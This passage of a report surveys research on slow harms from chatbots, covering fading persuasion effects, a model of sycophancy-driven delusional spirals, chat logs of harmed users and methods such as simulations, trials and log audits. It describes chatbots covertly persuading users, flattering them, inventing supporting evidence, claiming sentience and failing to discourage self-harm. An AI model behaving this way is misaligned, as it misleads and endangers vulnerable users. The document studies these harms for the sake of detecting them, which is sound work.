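The small dose doesn't fully explain why opinions moved so little. If opinions moved in proportion to the number of words, 120 words would have produced a shift of about 0.2 SD, six times the actual one. Even among people who met at least one argument for the assigned side, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD. Velez and colleagues also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. However, with effects this small, a difference between the thirds would have been hard to detect.

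A passing remark may be a weak form of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied a much stronger form in four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. AI models moved ratings by about 14 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8 points and professional canvassers by about 7.

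The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted a model to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A sentence or two in a conversation about household bills can contain very few claims.

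### How persuasion fades

The effect of some of the covert arguments had probably faded by the final survey. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within 24 hours of that survey, 0.059 SD among those who had one within seven days, and 0.034 SD among all respondents. This pattern is consistent with a fading effect, but people who often talk about money may differ from others in how easily they change their minds about basic income.

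A side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives better evidence of fading. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With a randomly chosen group, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, and with the rest it gave a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.168 SD during the experiment and by 0.101 SD three weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted their participants, after a longer gap.

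| Influence | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided chatbot on social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after 3 weeks, 0.06 to 0.08 after 5 to 8 weeks, 0.03 after 9 weeks |
| One conversation with a persuasive AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| One conversation with a human persuader (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months |
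| An AI's appeal for donations to charity (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21 pence more out of £1 | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

The 9-week figure for social media and the later figure for human persuaders are too small to distinguish from zero.

A fall from 0.168 to 0.101 SD in 21 days means that people lost about 2.4% of the effect each day, so it halved in roughly four weeks. That is close to the 2% daily recovery in the earlier examples, and slow enough for repeated pushes to add up. After a week, 84% of the effect would still be there. If people had the same conversation every week and each one added another 0.168 SD, the total would level off at about 1.1 SD:

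0.168 / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 1.1

The true figure would surely be lower, because people tire of hearing the same argument and easily persuaded people soon move as far as they will go. Still, the calculation shows that the result on basic income doesn't rule out accumulation, because the pushes in that experiment were too small and too rare to test it well.

Opinions also don't seem to recover at a constant rate. If an effect shrank by 2.4% a day, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh did. The two experiments covered different topics and people, but the most likely explanation is that most of a change in opinion fades within weeks or months and a small part lasts much longer. If so, the parts that remain could add up to a lasting change in someone who had many such conversations over several years. No experiment has run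 long enough to show whether this happens.

Few people seem to choose to have many political conversations with chatbots, which would limit how much chatbots can change their political views. On the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% were about abortion. They also cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of US conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, were about elections or voting.

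### When the chatbot agrees

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued against people's views on a subject the researchers chose, not one that agrees with users about something they bring up every day. Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT about his formula for 300 hours, and it kept telling him the formula was important. A user in such a case may read thousands of times more text than 120 words.

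Agreement is also less likely than persuasion to put people off. Even the restrained arguments for and against basic income made participants slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased (by 0.12 SD) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). By contrast, when Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let people try three unlabelled chatbots, just over half wanted to continue with the flattering one. Users who feel pushed can leave or argue back, but they have no reason to when the chatbot agrees with them.

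According to *An Echo Chamber of One*, most cases of AI-associated psychosis begin with harmless everyday use, and the person then drifts gradually as the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. The evidence for this account comes from simulations, chat logs and tests of models, not randomised trials with users.

### A model of a delusional spiral

It may seem that only a careless or unwell person could talk themselves into a false belief with a flattering chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a mathematical model of a perfectly logical user. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the model it is true, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

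1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
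4. The user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

With these numbers, each reply that supports the false belief multiplies the odds of it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reply that opposes it divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds,

odds of the false belief = 1.5^(supporting replies − opposing replies)

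One supporting reply raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%. The user needs 12 more supporting replies than opposing ones to become 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. The harm is cumulative because no single reply moves the user far.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common when just one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became sure of the false belief. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals. Sycophancy causes more because of feedback: a user who leans towards the false belief voices it more often, and the chatbot then supports it more often.

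Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. They first stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, so it could only choose which true facts to report. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, because a selection of true facts can mislead. They then made the user fully aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This helped even more against a very sycophantic chatbot, because the user soon learned to distrust it, but moderate sycophancy was harder to spot and still caused some spirals. Combining the remedies didn't eliminate spirals either.

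The model shows that logical reasoning alone doesn't protect people who rely on a biased source. It is much weaker evidence of how often real people spiral, because its simulated user never forgets anything, talks to nobody else and can't stop. Its recovery rate is therefore zero, whereas the experiments on persuasion found that effects fade. A simulated user who begins 99% sure of the truth will also nearly always state the truth, and a sycophantic chatbot will then confirm it. The model therefore explains how a half-formed suspicion could become a certainty better than it explains where an outlandish idea comes from.

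### Chat logs from delusional users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and in a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time.

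More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot ascribed great significance to the user or their ideas, and in about 21% it suggested that it was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, although a few very long ones raised the average to 82. The users mostly returned to the same ideas across conversations, so a limit on session length might not have stopped them.

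Users and chatbots also seemed to encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When either expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. These patterns are consistent with a feedback loop, but users who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more inclined both to express affection and to keep talking.

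The study has no comparison group of users who stayed well. Its definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user just said, which chatbots do in ordinary conversations, so some of the 70% is probably normal. The logs also can't show what would have happened to these users without a chatbot. They do show that repeated agreement was a large part of what the users received, which was not true of the arguments about basic income.

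### How a long history changes the replies

Because earlier messages feed into each new reply, the chatbot's behaviour can drift along with the user's beliefs. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) measured this in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* by giving five models different amounts of the same conversation history.

The conversation history was a 116-turn exchange between ChatGPT and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot has taken the name Anima and claims to be conscious. Each model was then given 12 worrying messages from Lee, for example about stopping his psychiatric medication. It answered them with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

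GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so a single-message test would have been enough to expose its risk. The two safest models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, instead intervened more strongly when they had the full history, perhaps because it contained more signs that Lee was ill.

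A short test can therefore make some models look safer than they are and others less safe. Nicholls and colleagues used only one invented user and mostly one answer per message, so the exact scores are uncertain. They ran the tests in December 2025, and since then GPT-4o has been retired and all the companies involved have released newer models.

In a later test based on real conversations, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time with 350 more messages of history. An extra 100 messages made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more common, even after the researchers accounted for how the original chatbot had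 behaved in those messages. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

All the models did better than the original chatbots on most measures. GPT-5.4, for instance, gave delusional replies in 15.6% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original logs. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original replies were bad. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same passages, its rate was 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large, and it is a fairer measure of the improvement.

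Test results differ on how much conversation history matters. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which compared matched conversations with and without delusional ideas, found that safety depended mainly on which model was replying and that the conversation's trajectory had a negligible effect. Developers can evidently build models that remain safe over a long conversation. Such a model would remove its half of the feedback loop, though a user could still become more certain by rereading old replies or moving to another chatbot.

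### How common such cases are

The available counts differ by orders of magnitude. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by late 2025. A study of chat logs by Moore and colleagues cites a review of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, which would be 700,000 people a week among a billion users. Nicholls and colleagues report that other researchers found comparable rates of severe distortions of reality in conversations with Claude.

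The 300 documented cases include only those in which someone came forward and blamed a chatbot, while the 700,000 people include anyone whose messages showed the signs, many of whom would have been ill anyway. Nobody knows what share of them ChatGPT made worse, but if it were one in a hundred, that would be 7,000 people, over 20 times the number of documented cases.

The best available figures suggest that signs of such states are rare, appearing in about 7 in 10,000 users in a given week. That is still a large number of people, and the share of cases that chatbots cause is unknown. The figures also cover only severe conditions, so they do not measure how many people have become a little too sure of a business idea or a grievance because a chatbot kept agreeing with them.

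### Which changes need repetition

Open persuasion works within minutes and without repetition, so a developer can measure its effect before release in a single session, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with several models. Such a test is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it, because few people have long political arguments with chatbots in ordinary use, and most of the effect fades.

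Covert persuasion is easier to detect in a chatbot's answers than in its users' beliefs. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD took thousands of participants and eight weeks, but anyone who compared the chatbot's answers to questions about jobs and taxes could have noticed how often basic income came up. Velez and colleagues suggest regular audits of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues worry about persuasion that is too subtle to notice in any one session, and a slight enough bias could escape an audit too. On the present evidence, a bias that slight would have little effect unless it touched subjects that people discuss often.

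Delusional spirals depend much more on repetition. A single session can show how readily a model agrees with a strange idea, and pasting in a long history can show whether the model gets worse as the conversation goes on. Neither shows how certain a real user would become after a month. The closest randomised evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found a shift in beliefs about AI consciousness after four weeks of conversations but not after one, although the timing of their questions may explain part of that difference.

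Belief drift probably happens most often when a chatbot keeps confirming an ordinary opinion about politics, a career or an ex-partner, but this case is the least studied. A survey that asks people only which side they are on would not show whether their opinions had hardened. The experiment on basic income couldn't measure this kind of influence, because none of its groups used a chatbot that was told to agree with participants.

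## Methods that could detect slow harms

The fastest methods for detecting slow harms depend most on guesswork. A simulation can finish before a model's release because it involves no people. A study that follows people for years provides much better evidence about them, but the model's developer may have withdrawn the model by the time the study ends.

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering evidence about long-term use:

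| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Expose nobody to harm, cost little to scale up, and can explore risks not yet seen in real use | Become unrealistic over long periods, rely on stereotypes, and can't reveal risks missing from the model's training data |
| Controlled trials | Random assignment isolates a cause, and researchers can question people at fixed times | People drop out or act differently when they know they are being watched, and most trials last only weeks |
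| Field studies | Show real behaviour across many people and tasks | Can't establish causes, companies hold most of the data, and people may reveal more than they agreed to share |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the three methods. Researchers can also shorten a trial by using early measurements to predict later outcomes, or extend a field study by linking chatbot use to health records.

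### Simulated users

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, an audit designed to find conversations in which supportive replies reinforce a user's particular vulnerability. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks a chatbot whether a door handle has contaminated them. The chatbot reassures them, and each answer may be kind and true, but the relief makes them want more reassurance and they ask again.

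The audit has four steps:

1. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. This gave 30 types of user.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each user. Its instructions ruled out direct requests for help with self-harm, violence or crime, so any harm had to come from less obvious requests.
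3. Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots, three times each, for at most ten turns. This produced 810 conversations.
4. Another model scored each turn from 1 to 10 on 39 scales. Three of the researchers, all psychiatrists, had chosen 13 of these as relevant to mental health.

On average, the chatbots' behaviour became more worrying as conversations went on, especially with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong soon after the first turn, and some recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

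The scoring seems reliable, since two different models gave very similar scores (a correlation of 0.9). However, the simulated user's job was to probe for weaknesses, so part of the rise may have come from the user pressing harder. Users who wanted reassurance had the lowest risk scores, although repeated reassurance is one of the clearest examples of a slow harm. The chatbots may have handled those requests well, or ten turns may have been too few for the harm to show.

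Archiwaranguprok and colleagues scripted the user's side of each scenario so that the user's condition worsens over three to five stages, following clinical models of how an illness develops. In the clinical model they used for psychosis, the risk of developing the full illness rises from 6% in the first stage to 49% in the fourth. The conversations totaled 157,054 turns.

This method can show at which stage a model starts to respond badly. The models tended to do worse with elderly users, which a test with one standard user would miss. But the simulated user gets worse no matter how good the replies are, so the method can't show whether a better chatbot would have prevented the decline.

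In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users who change in response to a chatbot. The users, aged 3 to 29, talk to an AI companion for 30 days, with up to seven turns a day. Each user has scores between 0 and 1 for psychological traits such as separation anxiety. Every evening, a language model reads the day's conversation and adjusts each score by at most 0.2. The next morning, another model turns the scores into thoughts and feelings for the model playing the user. The researchers ran 432 trials with six chatbot models and concluded that tests need about 20 days, or 140 turns, to give a stable estimate of risk.

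The 20 days depend heavily on the simulator's settings. With changes limited to 0.2 a day, a simulated child can go from no separation anxiety to the maximum in five days. If the limit were 0.02, it would take at least 50. The researchers set the limit and a language model generated the daily changes, so neither the speed nor the direction of change is based on observations of real children.

Their main measure was the share of trials in which the chatbot's average safety score so far was at least as high as its score on day 1. That share starts at 100% by definition. It would fall to roughly half even if scores varied at random with no trend, because about half of the trials would happen to start on a better-than-average day. By day 30 it averaged 47% across the six models, so the fall is weak evidence that the chatbots became less safe.

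The way a simulated person changes over months is a guess about how a real person would change. Li and colleagues write that simulated distress or dependence doesn't establish that real people would experience it. *CompanionSim* (2026) describes another set of simulated conversations with AI companions. It also recommends using such data alongside real interactions, but notes that these are hard to obtain. Simulations are most useful for checking how a model behaves after a long conversation and for choosing which behaviours to test on people.

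### Early signs of later harm

A surrogate measure is something researchers measure early to predict a later outcome. Doctors use blood pressure this way to predict strokes. For chatbots, a person's urge to return, measured after the first week, might predict how lonely they will be after six months.

Researchers first need earlier data on people whose urge and later loneliness are both known. They use these data to fit a formula that predicts one from the other, then run a new one-week experiment and apply the formula to everyone in it. Suppose the earlier data show that people with an urge 1 SD stronger ended up 0.4 SD lonelier. If a new model raises the urge by 0.2 SD in a week, the predicted effect on loneliness at six months is

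0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 SD

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind such predictions. The first, surrogacy, is that the early measure captures everything about the treatment that affects the later outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) traces this assumption to a 1989 proposal by Prentice. The second, comparability, is that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the old data and the new experiment.

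Either assumption could easily fail for chatbots. An assistant that answers every practical question might give people fewer reasons to call a friend without giving them an urge to chat, so measuring the urge would miss part of the effect. A link found among people who used a chatbot for homework may not hold for people who use one for company. Lonely people may also feel a stronger urge from the start and stay lonely, in which case the 0.4 would overstate the urge's effect.

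Online platforms have the most experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. For example, in 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time. Elaborate formulas often predict long-term effects no better than an early measurement of the outcome itself.

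The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and other poor content. After one month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Another group received only relevant notifications, and their time on the site fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year. Flattery could follow a similar pattern if people enjoy it at first and tire of it later.

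These companies were trying to predict use and revenue rather than harm. A platform counts repeated use as a success, but for someone who is dependent on a chatbot, repeated use may be the problem. The size of an effect is also harder to predict than its direction. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

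Researchers can only find out whether a surrogate works by running some long experiments and comparing its predictions with what happened. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". A formula built entirely from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as it has early measures. The longest randomised trial of repeated chatbot use described so far lasted eight weeks, so it can't show whether a first-week measure predicts harm at six months.

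A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once developers optimize for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to. A developer could similarly train a chatbot to end conversations in a way that lowers people's reported urge to return, without making them any less lonely six months later.

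### Trials that last weeks or months

A randomised trial produces results only when it ends, but a developer could start one with volunteers a few weeks before release and continue it afterwards.

Companies can run long experiments. Most of their tests last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, but at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more, and Facebook ran an experiment on notifications for over a year. A chatbot company could do the same and add a monthly questionnaire or a short test that users take without the assistant.

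With staggered access, a developer gives a new feature to randomly chosen groups at different times. Suppose one group gets a memory feature immediately, another after 8 weeks and a third after 16. Just before the third group gets it, the other two have had it for 16 and 8 weeks. If the feature makes people 0.01 standard deviations (SD) worse off each day and they recover from 2% of the accumulated effect each day, those two groups will be 0.45 and 0.34 SD worse off than the third. If they recover from half of the accumulated effect each day, both will be only 0.02 SD worse off. A single survey at that point would show whether the feature has an effect and whether the effect is still growing.

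Everyone eventually gets the feature, which makes the design fairer than leaving some people out permanently. However, the comparison with people who have never had it ends when the last group gets it, so detecting a harm that takes a year to appear would require much longer gaps between groups. People still waiting may also use a rival chatbot that already has the feature. Staggering access to chatbots as a whole would be harder, because so many people already use one.

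A developer could keep a small random group of users on an older version for a year. Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies often keep updating the new version during such an experiment, so the result reflects the combined effect of many updates. That makes it hard to judge any one update, but it is close to what ordinary users experience. The older version would still need safety fixes, or the comparison group could come to harm.

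Short experiments also tend to include too many heavy users, because people who rarely open the product may not open it during the test. A trial of slow harm also needs to keep questioning people after they stop using the chatbot. Some will have lost interest, but others may have stopped because it was harming them.

### Conversation logs

Developers already have extensive evidence in their users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, accept the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their values.

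A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. It also rated signs that a user might be especially easy to influence, including dependence on the AI and personal distress. Finally, the system grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group, so the researchers could see common patterns without reading anyone's messages.

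| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe distress or vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an average across all conversations would hide that difference.

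The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risk became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But it doesn't show that Claude was changing people, because the people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

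Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to average conversations. As with the GPT-4o update, user approval looks like a poor proxy for long-term benefit.

The main weakness for detecting slow harm is that Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately. Privacy restrictions prevented them from following a person from one conversation to the next. For the student who asks a chatbot about every decision, each conversation might be rated "mild", the rating for someone who asks whether to send a message but still makes the choice. Six months of such daily conversations would look the same as one conversation each from 180 different people. The ratings are also rough, since the check against human judgement counted the model's rating as close if it was within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

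OpenAI publishes some figures per user. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

The estimate is very sensitive to errors because the signs are rare. Suppose 0.05% of users are too attached and the detector finds all of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then report 0.15%, and two out of three flagged users would be false alarms. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also warns that future figures may not be comparable with these because its methods will change, which would make trends hard to detect.

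A weekly figure doesn't track individuals, so it also leaves the yearly total very uncertain. The total could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show the signs every week, to about 8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people do each week. These possibilities call for different responses, since a few people with a lasting problem need more help than many people who each had one difficult week.

A company could distinguish cumulative harms from acute incidents by following the same users over time, with their consent, and checking whether they ask for more help with similar decisions each month or whether risky exchanges start earlier in each conversation. Morrin suggests counting the turns before the first sign of risk, using methods that medical researchers use to measure how long patients go before an event. Researchers would also need to include enough heavy users. An analysis by OpenAI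 and the MIT Media Lab found that emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

Even a complete chat log doesn't show whether a person can still write without help, how often they see friends, or what they ask other chatbots. If their messages stop, the company can't tell from the log whether they have recovered or are in hospital.

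### Cohorts and health records

A cohort study follows a group of people, including some who don't use chatbots, for months or years. Researchers record how much each person uses chatbots and compare this with outcomes outside the chat, such as exam results, hospital admissions or time spent with friends. Such a study can detect harms that take longer to appear than any practical trial could last, but the first useful results may take a year or more.

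Dropout is a serious problem. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of the Character.AI users in their study in a year. At that rate, their 1,182 participants would shrink to about 60 after three years. Health and school records can help because they continue even when people stop answering surveys. But researchers still need to know how much each person used a chatbot, and companies have the best records of that.

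Users may differ from non-users in ways that researchers can't adjust for. Measuring the same people before and after they start using a chatbot gives stronger evidence, especially if they didn't choose to get access, as when a school gives every pupil an account.

For rare illnesses, it is faster to start with patients and look back at their chatbot use. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people with a first episode of psychosis had used chatbots heavily in the previous year, compared with 100 of 1,000 similar people without psychosis. Researchers would compare the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

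(150/850) / (100/900) ≈ 1.6

A ratio of 1.6 would be a reason to investigate further, but it would not show that chatbots had caused the illness, because people in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot at night. Researchers could use dated logs, shared with patients' consent, to check whether the heavy use began before the first symptoms.

Morrin's plan to link donated conversations to health records includes a permanent system for collecting this kind of evidence. Clinicians would send short reports of suspected cases, and researchers would look for later hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Participants could also join supervised experiments, for instance with chatbots that vary in how much they flatter users.

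Data on suspected cases alone would not show the background rate of chatbot use. Clinics would also have to ask other patients about their chatbot use, and researchers would need the same information from healthy people.

### What drug regulators ask for

Medicine has a standard for products that people use for a long time. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs that patients take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on it, and the agency's page *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as the current version.

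Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should have taken a new drug, including those who took it only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious side effect, that counts as reasonable assurance that the true yearly rate is no higher than 3%. This is the rule of three, which can be applied to the other numbers too. The last column shows how many people each rate would affect if a chatbot had a billion users.

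| Length of use | People | Highest rate still plausible if nobody is harmed | Among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | About 1,500 | 0.2% | 2 million |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% | 10 million to 5 million |
| One year | 100 | 3% | 30 million |

A model developer could easily find 1,500 volunteers, but even if none of them came to harm, the results would not rule out serious harm to millions of people. According to the guideline, testing before approval is not expected to find side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Regulators accept this limit partly because most side effects appear in the first few months and most drugs have far fewer than a billion users.

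The guideline also lists exceptions that call for larger or longer studies, including drugs that might cause delayed harm, drugs that might add to an already common illness, and drugs whose benefit is small or uncertain. A chatbot for lonely people could meet all of these conditions.

If a developer recruited 600 people for six months and gave half of them the chatbot, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 SD. To have the same chance of detecting 0.1 SD, roughly the change in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks, it would need about 3,200 people. Paying each of them $10 a week to answer questions would come to $832,000 over 26 weeks. Staff and software would add to that, but a large AI company could afford the total, and the six-month duration would be a bigger obstacle than the money.

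### Delay, privacy and consent

Delaying a release can cause harm. Half of the world's countries have 13 or fewer mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to Weilnhammer and colleagues, and some people turn to chatbots because they can't get other help. Newer models also did better in most of the researchers' tests, so a six-month wait could leave users with a more dangerous model.

Li and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the product. A tool for one isolated task would need less testing than a personal adviser people use every day. Developers could also introduce safeguards that are easy to reverse while longer studies continue. Drug regulators make a similar compromise. The guideline requires one-year results before approval in the United States and Japan but allows companies to submit them afterwards in Europe.

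Privacy is harder to protect when testing for slow harms, because researchers have to follow the same person over time. A system that monitors growing dependence could build a detailed record of someone's fears and relationships, which a thief, employer or advertiser could misuse. Li and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as little data as possible, keeping it for a limited time and restricting access. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. Researchers can still estimate averages, but they need data from more people, and the noise makes it harder to notice when a particular person needs help.

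Studying only volunteers avoids much of the problem, but volunteers may differ from other users. Someone who is ashamed of how much they depend on a chatbot is probably less likely to donate their conversations, which could make the estimate of harm too low. But people who feel harmed may be especially keen to take part, which would raise the estimate.

Consent is also complicated when a study lasts for months. People may agree to share messages about work and later start discussing a divorce. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they share during the study. Trials are harder to justify when they give people more of a behaviour that researchers suspect is harmful. A trial could instead give half of the participants less flattery than the ordinary product contains, which can answer much the same question.

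### Measuring the dose

A trial of one model may end after that model has been replaced, but its results can still be useful if the researchers measured the dose. Suppose they test three levels of flattery for six months and find that satisfaction with friends falls by 0, 0.10 and 0.25 SD at levels 0, 1 and 2. A year later, a developer can quickly measure how flattering a new model is from its replies. If it scores 1.5, the expected fall is about 0.175 SD, halfway between the results for levels 1 and 2.

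Kirk and colleagues tested a scale of warmth on people and then placed 100 models on it. Researchers could now place a newer model on the same scale, even though few people still use the version of Llama in the trial. The results also show why a trial needs more than two levels of warmth. Attachment peaked at half strength, which a comparison of only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed.

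A dose is also a kind of surrogate, and it can fail for similar reasons. A more capable model might flatter people more convincingly with the same number of compliments. It might also have a new behavior that matters more than flattery and that nobody has measured. Developers would need to repeat the trials, perhaps every year or two, to check that the relationship between dose and harm still holds.

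For loss of skill, the relevant dose may be the share of a person's work that the assistant takes over. Researchers can't measure this from the assistant's replies alone, so they would have to ask people which tasks they still do themselves, or observe them at work. A finding that people keep their skill if they write half of their own reports but lose it if they write none could still be useful several models later.
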